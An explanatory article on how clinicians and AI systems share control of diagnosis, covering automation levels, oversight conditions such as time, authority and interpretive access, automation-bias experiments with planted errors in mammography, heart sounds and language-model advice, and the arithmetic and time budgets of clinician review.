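# Shared control between clinicians and AI in diagnosis: the time, authority and access to reasoning that oversight requires

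## What shared control means in clinical diagnosis

In shared control of clinical diagnosis, a clinician and an artificial intelligence (AI) system both contribute to the decision on a case, and the clinician can change that decision before it affects the patient. A radiologist shares control when reading a scan on which software has marked suspicious areas, as does a family doctor who corrects and approves a diagnosis that a language model drafted. Under total delegation, by contrast, the AI's output takes effect without a clinician examining the case.

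The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, as BMJ Future Health (2026) notes. Medicine took the name for this rule, "clinician in the loop" or "human in the loop", from engineering. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes it as a requirement that individual clinicians review each AI recommendation and use it safely and effectively, and reports the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II's view that current oversight relies on it too heavily. The rule itself requires only that a review happen. Whether the review protects anyone depends on the clinician's time to examine the case, authority to overrule or stop the system, and interpretive access, which means what the clinician can see and understand of the evidence, reasoning,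 confidence and limits behind an output.

### Sharing control and trading control

The vocabulary of shared control is much older than medical AI. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, trace it to 1967, when Ferrell and Sheridan studied how people operate a robot at a distance. They described supervisory control, in which a person sets intermediate goals and the machine reaches some of them unaided. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, distinguished sharing control, in which the human and computer work on the same task at the same time, from trading control, in which they work on it at different times. Researchers still use this distinction.

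A modern car can offer both shared and traded control. Some lane-keeping systems share control with the driver. The driver and a motor both apply force to the steering wheel, so the driver feels at once what the automation is doing. Adaptive cruise control holds the distance to the car in front while the driver watches and occasionally takes over, and *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) classes it as traded control.

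A well-known weakness of trading control is that the person spends most of the time supervising and then has to perform well just when the automation reaches its limits. De Winter and colleagues list six pitfalls of this kind, including reduced situation awareness, fading manual skills and uneven mental workload. Many researchers hope that sharing control avoids them, because a person who never leaves the task does not have to return to it. Abbink and colleagues also hope so, but concede that solid evidence is lacking, since most experiments compared shared control with manual control rather than with trading. De Winter and colleagues, who debated the question in front of students for a decade, end with the compromise that sharing works better in moderately complex surroundings and trading in simple ones. Their judgment is about driving and can't readily be treated as a finding about hospitals.

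Abbink and colleagues reserve "shared control" for a human and a robot who act together, continuously, on a task that either could do alone under ideal circumstances. They explicitly exclude decision support systems, because these help a person perceive but leave the person to act. By this definition, a radiologist who looks at an AI's marks and then writes a report is not sharing control. De Winter and colleagues complain that even experts use the term for any interaction in which the automation is imperfect and the human has a vital role. The clinical sense given above is open to that complaint. It is closer to an older usage by Endsley and Kaber, quoted by Abbink and colleagues, in which human and computer both generate options and the human keeps full control over the choice.

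One requirement from robotics still applies unchanged, though. Abbink and colleagues write that when human and robot conflict, the human should have "the time and ability to influence the robot's actions." In their example, a user steers a wheelchair through a brain–machine interface, and the system has to announce a turn early enough for the user to overrule it. A diagnosis takes longer than a turn, but it also has a point after which a clinician's objection is useless.

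Sheridan and Verplank also proposed a scale of ten levels of automation, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated in 2000 in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person. For diagnosis, the step from level 5 to level 6 is arguably the important one, because if a busy clinician does nothing, the output is held back at level 5 but takes effect at level 6.

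The same three researchers split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. Software that searches a scan for bleeding may do nearly all of the analysis but have no part in the decision. A single automation score for the whole system would hide how much of the decision the software makes, which is what a patient cares about.

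### One head scan under four arrangements

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who has a CT scan of the head (a set of X-ray cross-sections) to find or rule out acute bleeding. An AI tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A missed or late finding may seriously harm the patient, and a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary intervention. Clinicians and the AI can share control in very different ways, even with the same scan and software.

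In the most familiar form of shared control, the clinician decides with AI advice. A radiologist, for example, looks at the images and the regions the AI has highlighted, then writes her own report. She can change her mind until she issues the report, and she answers for it. According to *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, a 2026 article on AI in diabetes care, physicians who use a decision-support tool may be held responsible because they make the final decision and should have verified the output. A hospital may share the liability if it deployed an untested tool or failed to train its staff, and a developer may share it if the system was flawed.

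Most published research concerns this arrangement, in which the clinician accepts or rejects a suggestion. Wilson, Natali and colleagues, in *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, call the clinician in this role a controller. They found the role in 49 of 70 studies that evaluated human and algorithm together under at least partly realistic conditions. None of the 70 studies had the human and algorithm each give an initial opinion and then decide together as peers. The sample probably underrepresents systems that write whole reports, because it started from the most relevant and most cited papers in one database, and Wilson and colleagues found little research on language models in clinical workflows.

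Such systems belong to the second arrangement, in which the AI drafts and the clinician signs off. For the head scan, the software produces a finished report that reads "no acute haemorrhage", and the radiologist approves, edits or rejects it. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, describes a comparable step in a system for prostate cancer, in which radiologists use patient information that the algorithm lacks to confirm, modify or reject its assessment of an MRI scan. This arrangement makes it less certain who examines the case. A careful radiologist reads the images before the draft, but a hurried one may read only the draft, and her signature looks the same either way unless the software or the hospital requires more. The outcome stays open until she signs, after which the emergency physician is likely to act on the report.

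The clinician's signature makes her answerable for the decision, at least formally, but it doesn't settle whether she made the decision herself. In Europe, that is also a legal question. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects people from certain decisions based solely on automated processing, and *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* warns that formal human involvement may not be enough where the clinician routinely defers to the AI.

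In the third arrangement, case-level delegation, the AI decides alone on a defined subset of cases and passes the rest to clinicians. A hospital might let the software issue the report whenever it rates a head scan as clearly normal. *Beyond Benchmarks*, an article on testing medical AI, describes a version with three outcomes: the hospital accepts outputs when it can predict a clear success, rejects them when it can predict a failure, and sends borderline cases for human review. If our patient's scan falls in the delegated subset, no radiologist examines it, so an error gets corrected only if someone else, such as an emergency physician whose patient keeps getting worse, notices it. Responsibility moves away from the radiologist, who never saw the scan, and towards the hospital that set the rule and the developer that vouched for the software.

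This is the arrangement closest to traded control, which Abbink and colleagues consider a good choice only if the person has enough time to get back into the task and the system detects every situation that needs a human and signals it in time. The second condition is hard to meet because the software does not pass on a scan that it wrongly rates as clearly normal. Software that only moves suspicious scans to the front of the radiologist's queue is a milder case, since she still reads them all, though a wrong rating can leave a bleeding patient waiting.

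Finally, the AI may decide every case. The clearest examples so far are in eye care. Wilson and colleagues describe a study in which a non-specialist positioned a device at the patient's eye and made a referral if the algorithm's output called for one. They call this role a recipient, because the person carries out a decision without helping to make it. For the head scan, the software's result would go straight into the record and trigger treatment or discharge. Clinicians could still oversee the system as a whole. Gaube and colleagues mention a senior radiologist who audits past diagnoses, and a safety officer who watches for drift, a change in the system's performance over time. Both may protect later patients, but an audit a month later would be too late to help the patient who had the scan. The hospital and the developer are answerable for the result, but how responsibility is divided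 between them is unsettled. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, an article on the legitimacy of clinical AI, argues that patients should be able to identify who is answerable for a consequential decision and ask for a human to reconsider it.

What a hospital can expect from its clinicians depends on how control is shared. Gaube and colleagues name three ways in which oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. Handover means that a human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, and case-level delegation depends on it. Error detection means that a human spots a bad output and overrides it, which is the purpose of a sign-off. Synergy means that a human corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone well enough for the pair to outperform either the human or the system alone. People who promote AI as a source of advice usually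 promise synergy.

The boundaries between the roles are also less firm in practice. Wilson and colleagues point out that a controller who accepts every output has become a recipient, and a recipient who distrusts the output may start to control it. Gaube and colleagues write that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

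### What the reviewing clinician needs

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen tried to name those means in *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* that came from a collaboration between Duke Health and Erasmus MC in Rotterdam. According to the summary in Duke Health's *Comment*, human judgment works as a safety mechanism under four conditions: clinicians must know the system, have enough time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it, and be able to intervene in practice. Yu (2026) restates these conditions more abstractly in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*. The table lists both versions alongside the requirements of time, authority and interpretive access; the failures in the last column are hypothetical.

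| Condition | Yu's term | Requirement | A failure on the head scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Epistemic capacity | Interpretive access | The radiologist does not know that the software tends to miss small bleeds |
| Time to assess outputs | Cognitive space | Time | She has to clear the next draft before she can open the images behind this one |
| Authority to challenge | Decisional authority | Authority | Hospital policy lets her comment on a draft but not reject it |
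| Practical ability to intervene | Intervention effectiveness | Authority, and partly time | She may reject the draft, but the emergency department already has it |

Interpretive access includes more than knowledge of the system, which a clinician can acquire before any scan arrives. For image-analysis tools, *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, a 2026 article on the ethics of AI-assisted care, sets the minimum for that knowledge at the tool's validated performance, its known failure modes and the make-up of the populations on which developers trained it, so that the clinician can judge whether the output is reliable for a particular patient. A radiologist could know the software's error rates and still not know why it flagged a particular scan. Interpretive access also includes information about the individual case, such as which region of the scan produced the high probability and how confident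 the model is.

Authority covers two of the conditions, the right to overrule a system and the technical means to do so, which are separate because a clinician may have the right without the means. *The EU AI Act*, a 2026 compliance guide for healthcare facilities, asks that the people who oversee a high-risk system have both the authority and the technical means to adapt it or switch it off.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* summarises it, covers interpretive access and authority but not time. It requires that overseers of high-risk systems understand the system's capabilities and limits, interpret its outputs, stay alert to over-reliance, and be able to disregard, override or interrupt it. A clinician with ten seconds per case can hardly use that access or authority. *Beyond Automation*, an article on medical responsibility, includes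 time and argues that a process with a human formally in the loop may remain "substantively machine-led" if conditions like these are absent.

Other lists go further. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, calls for clinicians to be able to inspect the underlying clinical information themselves and to carry on safely when the system is unavailable. The second requirement doesn't fit neatly into any of the four conditions, because it concerns whether clinicians can still do the work unaided.

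The papers agree a fair amount, but they offer arguments rather than empirical findings, and the arguments are not independent, since Yu cites the commentary directly. Yu also writes that whether such safeguards protect patients "is ultimately empirical", which seems right. The commentary's most important practical point may be that institutions must build these conditions into every stage of a system's life, from procurement through monitoring to decommissioning, rather than rely on individual vigilance. For example, a radiologist cannot give herself more time per scan, because whoever decided how many radiologists to employ has already set that limit.

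### How an AI's answer affects the clinician's own

A radiologist may have all of this and still approve a wrong draft, because seeing an answer changes how a person looks for one.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking, even when it contradicts other evidence or the clinician's own judgment. A radiologist with this bias would notice a faint bright patch on the head scan but still sign "no acute haemorrhage" because the software gave a low probability.

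Anchoring happens when the first answer a clinician sees pulls their final judgment toward it. A referring doctor's note that suggests migraine can anchor a radiologist just as an AI draft can.

Cognitive forcing is a procedure that makes clinicians think for themselves, for example by having them record their own answer before they see the AI's. It aims to weaken both effects. It takes time because clinicians have to work through the case before getting any help.

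The four arrangements differ in how easily clinicians can form their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer. When the AI only advises, a hospital can choose whether the clinician or the AI goes first, and Wilson and colleagues note that the effect can differ with the order. When a radiologist signs off on an AI draft, she normally sees the AI's answer first. The hospital could hide the draft until she has noted her own reading, but by then she has done much of the work that the draft was meant to save.

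## How often clinicians catch a wrong AI output

A clinician who reviews an AI's outputs can correct wrong answers, but she can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Her catch rate is the share of wrong outputs she corrects, and her wrongful override rate is the share of right outputs she changes to wrong ones. The wrongful override rate can matter more when the AI is accurate, although people who argue for keeping a clinician in the loop usually have the catch rate in mind.

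### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a head scan shows bleeding. Call the AI's error rate e, the clinician's catch rate d and her wrongful override rate w. After her review, the errors that remain are the AI's errors that she let through, e(1 − d), and the errors that she introduced, (1 − e)w. The final error rate is therefore

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)w

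The AI is wrong in a fraction e of cases. The clinician corrects a fraction d of its wrong outputs and mistakenly changes a fraction w of its correct ones. Her review lowers the error rate only when e·d exceeds (1 − e)·w, which means she removes more errors than she adds.

Wrongly changing even a small share of an AI's correct outputs can cancel the benefit of catching half its errors. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 scans, the AI is wrong on 100 and a radiologist catches half of those errors, leaving 50. If she also wrongly changes 5% of the 900 correct outputs, she adds 45 errors, and the final error rate is 9.5%, slightly better than the AI's 10%. If she wrongly changes 6%, she adds 54 errors, and the rate is 10.4%, which is worse than with no review.

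As the AI improves, clinicians have fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs they could wrongly override, so review stops helping at a lower wrongful override rate. The table shows that rate.

| AI error rate | Clinician catches 20% of errors | Clinician catches 50% | Clinician catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.0% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 8.9% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
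| 2% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

This calculation gives every error the same weight, but a missed bleed is usually far worse for the patient than a false alarm. A radiologist who finds bleeds the AI missed but also adds false alarms could therefore raise the total error rate and still do good. A hospital can account for this by running the calculation separately for scans with and without bleeding. When there are more than two possible diagnoses, a clinician may also recognize that the AI is wrong but choose another wrong answer, so only a change to the right diagnosis counts as a catch.

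A bigger difficulty is that a hospital can't calculate d or w from its records, because it seldom knows at the time which outputs were wrong. It can count overrides, but the count is ambiguous. If the AI is wrong on 10% of scans and the radiologist overrides 9.5% of its outputs, she may be catching 95% of the errors and overriding no correct outputs, which leaves a final error rate of 0.5%. She may also be catching no errors and overriding about one in ten correct outputs, which raises the error rate to 19.5%. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, proposes override rates only as an exploratory indicator to study alongside clinical audit, because a low rate may mean that doctors are uncritical or that the model is accurate.

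To measure the two rates, researchers need enough cases in which they know the AI is wrong, so they usually plant the errors.

### Planted errors in mammography

The best-known figures come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

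The table gives the results by experience, as Sánchez reports them. The last column applies the formula above to the 40 test mammograms, on which the simulated AI had an error rate of 30%.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong (catch rate) | Calculated final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
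| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced readers missed more than half of the planted errors. All three groups also overrode 18 to 20% of the correct suggestions. By these figures, only the very experienced readers were more accurate overall than the simulated AI, by about one percentage point. These calculated totals are rough because the boundaries between neighbouring BI-RADS categories are not sharp, and some overrides counted as wrong may have been defensible differences of opinion.

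Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. Part of what researchers call automation bias may just be how doctors respond to any advice when they are unsure.

In a newer study, *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. The set included 14 cases with false-negative AI results and 14 with false-positive ones, according to Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

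The readers found most of these cancers on their own but far fewer with the AI's help, and eye tracking may explain why. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that fixation rates fell and gazes grew shorter in cases where the AI had missed a cancer. Many readers seem to have looked less closely at places the software hadn't marked, rather than weighing the AI's opinion against their own and siding with it. The study is small, but it compares the same readers with and without AI, so the drop is hard to attribute to weak readers or hard cases.

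### Heart sounds from a failing system

A system may also work well for months and then start to fail, for example because of a technical fault or a change in the patients it is used on. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated such a failure in cardiac auscultation, which is listening to the heart for murmurs and other abnormal sounds. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, looked at two visualisations of each recording, and classified the sound as normal or abnormal.

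The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, with 97% sensitivity and 89% specificity (the share of normal sounds that it correctly identifies as normal), but they had edited its recommendations by hand. The recordings, half normal and half abnormal, came in four blocks of ten, and the AI was right on 90%, 60%, 50% and 0% of them. Its single error in the first block was a false alarm. Later errors also included misses (abnormal sounds called normal), and in the last block every label was reversed. The researchers also paired the sounds in that block with pictures from other recordings, as an extra sign that something had gone badly wrong.

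The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the opening block to 58% in the last. In the opening block, they did worse than the AI, which was right nine times in ten. They must have overturned about 10% of its right answers if they never caught its one error, and about 21% if they always caught it. In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so the participants' accuracy was also their catch rate. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would catch half the errors, so 58% isn't impressive.

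Few participants noticed that the system had become less reliable. After the experiment, six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned the change unprompted. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed it. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, so participants were still about neutral towards a system that had got everything wrong in that block.

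Doctors may not notice an AI's error any sooner when they can see how patients fare. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues. Doctors judged a treatment for a fictitious disease in patients whom an AI had wrongly sorted into highly sensitive and less sensitive groups. In one experiment, the treatment worked moderately well in both groups, but the doctors rated it highly effective in the patients labelled highly sensitive. In the other, patients healed just as often without the treatment, and the doctors missed this too. Judging a treatment is a different task from making a diagnosis, but the results suggest that trusting a label can distort how doctors interpret evidence against it.

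Schlicker and colleagues propose two criteria for successful oversight: the clinician and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or no worse than the clinician alone. In the first block, their participants failed to beat the AI. In the three later blocks, they beat the AI but were less accurate than participants were without it.

A hospital should choose its criterion according to what it would do otherwise. If the alternative is letting the AI decide alone, clinicians using the AI have to beat it. If the alternative is switching the AI off, they have to match their own unaided performance. If a hospital checks only whether its clinicians improve on the AI, they will look best when the AI is at its worst. In the last block, random guessing would have beaten the AI. By Gaube and colleagues' definition, synergy requires the clinician and AI together to outperform both the AI alone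 and the unaided clinician.

### Why a first answer of their own did not help

Half of the participants in the heart-sound experiment worked under cognitive forcing. They listened to the sound and recorded a classification and a confidence rating before seeing the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their answer. The other half saw the recommendation before hearing the sound. Schlicker and colleagues expected forcing to help participants override wrong recommendations, but in the last block the forcing group reached 52% and the other group reached 65%.

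The forcing group's first answers help to explain this. They were about as accurate in the last block, where the AI was always wrong, as in the first. Final accuracy in the last block could therefore fall below first-answer accuracy only if participants replaced right answers with wrong ones. After listening, they often wrote down the correct classification, then changed it when the AI disagreed. Clinicians who form their own answer first still need a way to judge whether it or the AI's is right.

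Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy may have led participants to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. In the forcing group, confidence in the first answer had dropped significantly by the third block, while trust in the AI did not drop significantly until the fourth. Such deference could be reasonable. Suppose a doctor believes the 96% figure and thinks she is right 75% of the time. If her errors and the AI's are independent, the AI is right in 89% of their disagreements. She should defer to it given what she believes, but the 96% figure is out of date.

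The doctor could detect a malfunctioning AI by tracking how often she disagrees with it. She would expect to disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about 27% of cases, and with an AI that is always wrong on 75%. A doctor who takes cases one at a time may never add up her disagreements, but software could easily do so. The researchers argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect a malfunction than the doctor treating a single patient, because they can track shifts across many patients.

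The result is weak evidence that forcing does harm. Each group had 24 people, who classified ten sounds in the last block, and their scores varied widely. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations gives the 12.5-point gap a standard error of about 7 points, so the gap in that block could be chance. However, the interaction between group and block over the whole experiment was statistically significant (p = 0.037). The experiment is unlikely to have missed a large benefit from forcing.

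Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. The blocks always came in the same order, so they can't rule out order effects. The last block combined an AI that was always wrong with mismatched pictures, and they can't say which of the two mainly caused the results. The forcing group's steady first answers suggest that the pictures alone did little harm. The AI's decline was also fast and continuous, whereas a real malfunction might be subtle or come and go. More than a third of the participants were students, and all of them worked in a quiet room without a patient, other clinical information or the time pressure of a ward.

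Other evidence favours letting the clinician answer first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own judgment became noticeably more likely to defer to it. Among physicians, deference was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first. The heart sounds findings may differ because a fluent explanation can shape how a doctor reads the whole case, while the single word "abnormal" gives her little to take in. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and for now a hospital would be rash to rely on the order of answers as its main protection.

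### Wrong advice from a language model

Language models give reasons with their diagnoses, and a doctor may find such an answer harder to check than a mark on an image. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and Ayesha Ali, of the Lahore University of Management Sciences, and four colleagues have run two randomised trials on what happens when the answer is wrong. The first appeared as a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and *NEJM AI* published the final version in 2026 under a slightly different title.

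The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources. One group got unaltered recommendations, while the other got recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

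Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). The doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

These averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three in which the advice was sound, so they understate the errors' effect on the other three. If the doctors with flawed advice did as well as the other group on the sound cases, they found the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. This figure is an estimate, not a result from the trial. Doctors who read the wrong advice may have caught the errors even less often, because consulting ChatGPT was optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports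 that only about 70% of participants did so.

The trial can't show that training in AI is useless because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained group. The course may have reduced the damage by a lot or not at all. The trial also had no comparison group of doctors working without AI, so it can't test the flawed advice against Schlicker and colleagues' criterion of unaided performance. It does show that wrong advice could still do considerable harm after 20 hours of instruction, including instruction in this kind of criticism.

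In their second trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tried to direct doctors' attention with behavioural nudges, which are small cues that steer a choice without restricting it. They reported it in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, both groups received deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to calibrate their expectations, and a rating for each case, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating averaged the judgments of three language models from different families.

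The doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging and fits with the heart-sound experiment. Cognitive forcing requires the same effort on every case and adds no information about the AI, whereas a warning on a particular case shows the doctor where her effort is likely to help and gives her a reason to keep her own answer when it differs from the AI's. Explanations have also been proposed as a source of such information, but AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment with biased AI predictions in which they brought no statistically significant improvement.

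The nudge result calls for caution for two reasons. First, the trial tested both cues together, so the benchmark figure may have contributed nothing. If Schlicker and colleagues are right about the advertised 96%, a general accuracy figure could even do harm once a system has begun to fail. Second, the researchers deliberately inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, which gave the three other models a fair chance of detecting them. When a language model goes wrong by itself, other models may well make the same error, perhaps because they were trained on similar text, and the traffic light would then show green on a wrong answer. The 7.6 points are probably closer to the best case than to what a hospital should expect.

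Neither trial provided much evidence about wrongful overrides, which may be a large part of the problem when clinicians use language models. Sánchez reviews an earlier trial in which physicians scored 76% on complex written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access evidently failed to benefit from a good deal of correct reasoning, but it is unclear why. Some may have prompted the model badly and never seen its best answer, while others may have seen it and rejected it.

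### What planted errors show about practice

In all of these experiments, the AI was wrong much more often than a hospital would tolerate: on 30% of the test mammograms in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, on half of the cases in both Lahore trials, and on half of the heart sounds overall. The researchers had little choice, because at an error rate of 2%, a radiologist who reads 50 mammograms will see one wrong output on average, which is too few to estimate a catch rate.

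A high error rate in a study doesn't in itself distort the catch rate, since researchers calculate it only from the wrong outputs. But it may change how participants behave, and it isn't clear in which direction. A doctor who has seen several errors in an hour may be on her guard, in which case she would catch a smaller share of errors in a clinic where the last one was weeks ago. Schlicker and colleagues likewise expect long reliance on a highly accurate system to increase trust. On the other hand, misjudging a recording in a study harms nobody. In a clinic, a doctor may be more careful, can examine the patient, and often has other test results that contradict the AI.

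The mix of cases can also affect how often clinicians catch errors. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a study of how mammography readers respond to AI support and to the share of cancers, warns that a reading list with more cancers than usual may unconsciously shift the point at which a radiologist calls an image suspicious, which would change both her catch rate and her wrongful override rate. Researchers who edit an AI's answers by hand can also place errors in easy cases, whereas real systems may be wrong more often on hard ones, where the clinician most needs help and is least able to see that it is bad.

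For these reasons, the percentages shouldn't be used directly in the formula as estimates for a hospital. Sánchez sensibly concludes that the mammography experiment establishes that radiologists are susceptible to incorrect advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening. Comparisons between groups in the same experiment probably apply to other settings better than the percentages do. If a warning light helps doctors when half of the advice is wrong, there is some reason to hope that it also helps when 2% is wrong, but this needs testing because people may stop looking at a light that is nearly always green.

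How researchers score answers also affects what the results mean. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation, counted a resident's response as automation bias if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. That measure includes residents who would have made the same mistake without AI. To separate these mistakes from those the AI caused, researchers have to know how the same people, or a comparable group, answer unaided. Taib and colleagues had that information, as did Schlicker and colleagues for their forcing group, so their findings of harm are more convincing than a low catch rate alone would be.

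Evidence from real consultations is scarce and, so far, a little more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, included a comparison of physicians' notes from consultations with and without support from a chatbot called PreA. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. They take this as evidence that the physicians did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote, and it does count against wholesale copying. But the comparison looked for systematic differences across many notes and didn't follow individual wrong outputs, so it could have missed a handful of dangerous errors that physicians accepted.

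## How much time review takes, and what time pressure does

The doctors in the first Lahore trial had more than twelve minutes for each case, and wrong advice still misled some of them. A clinician who reviews AI outputs on an ordinary shift may have only seconds. Hospitals can budget for review time as they budget for beds, and check whether the review they promise is possible before they install a system.

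### A budget for review

The time needed for review is the number of outputs in a shift multiplied by the minutes an adequate review of each one takes. If software drafts 60 reports in a shift and a radiologist needs two minutes to check each one adequately, she needs 120 minutes. If her department has scheduled only 30, she can adequately review 15 drafts or spend half a minute on each of the 60.

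Now suppose that three of the drafts are wrong, spread evenly over the shift, and that she catches half of the errors in the drafts she fully reviews. With 120 minutes, she would catch 1.5 errors on average. If she fully reviewed only 15 drafts, she would catch about 0.4. The other 45 drafts would either wait or go out unexamined, and if they went out, the department would have delegated them to the AI without deciding to.

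She will correct more wrong drafts by skimming all 60 than by fully reviewing 15 if half a minute on each is enough for her to correct more than one in eight of the wrong ones. She may well manage that when the errors are obvious, such as when a report describes the wrong patient. A small bleed that the software missed is harder to catch, because she has to read the scan to find it.

The two minutes are the hardest figure to establish. A department can count its outputs and its scheduled minutes, but an adequate review requires going back to the evidence, and a clinician can easily spend the time rereading the draft instead. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment on business briefs in which reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it. All 16 wrong figures that went uncorrected were in reviews where no such line was looked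 up.

Reviewers in the same experiment checked less when they overestimated the drafter's accuracy. When they believed its error rate was 3% but it was really 30%, 29 of 40 reviews included no lookup. Checking less saved 21 minutes per draft but led to 135 minutes of later work, assuming, as the experiment did, that each missed error creates 600 minutes of work. The reviewers seem to have been language models, so I would not apply the numbers to doctors. But a hospital that tells its clinicians how accurate a system is could shorten their reviews in the same way.

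### Tumour estimates against a ten-second clock

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of time pressure on clinicians who use AI. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated tumour cell percentage, the share of cells in a tissue sample that are tumour cells. Some genetic tests work only if this share is high enough. If a pathologist overestimates it, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Pathologists normally estimate by eye because counting the cells takes too long.

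Twenty-five of the 28 participants were pathologists, and more than half of the group had over 15 years' experience. They judged 20 images without help, then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate, a display of the cells it had detected and example images meant to explain its reasoning. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The researchers used a working AI and did not plant errors. They had trained it on one set of breast cancer images, and it was highly accurate on about half of the study's images but made substantial errors on the rest.

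The AI helped on average. The table shows how far the experts' estimates were from the reference value, in percentage points.

| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The improvement with AI was statistically significant. The time limit had a weaker effect, which was significant only in a one-sided test on the unaided estimates.

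Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one kind of DNA sequencing requires. They counted judgments in which an expert was initially on the correct side of the threshold but followed incorrect AI advice to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 AI-assisted judgments, or 7%. In 29 others, correct AI advice turned a wrong judgment into a right one. Although the AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average, it moved slightly more of them to the wrong side of the threshold than to the correct side.

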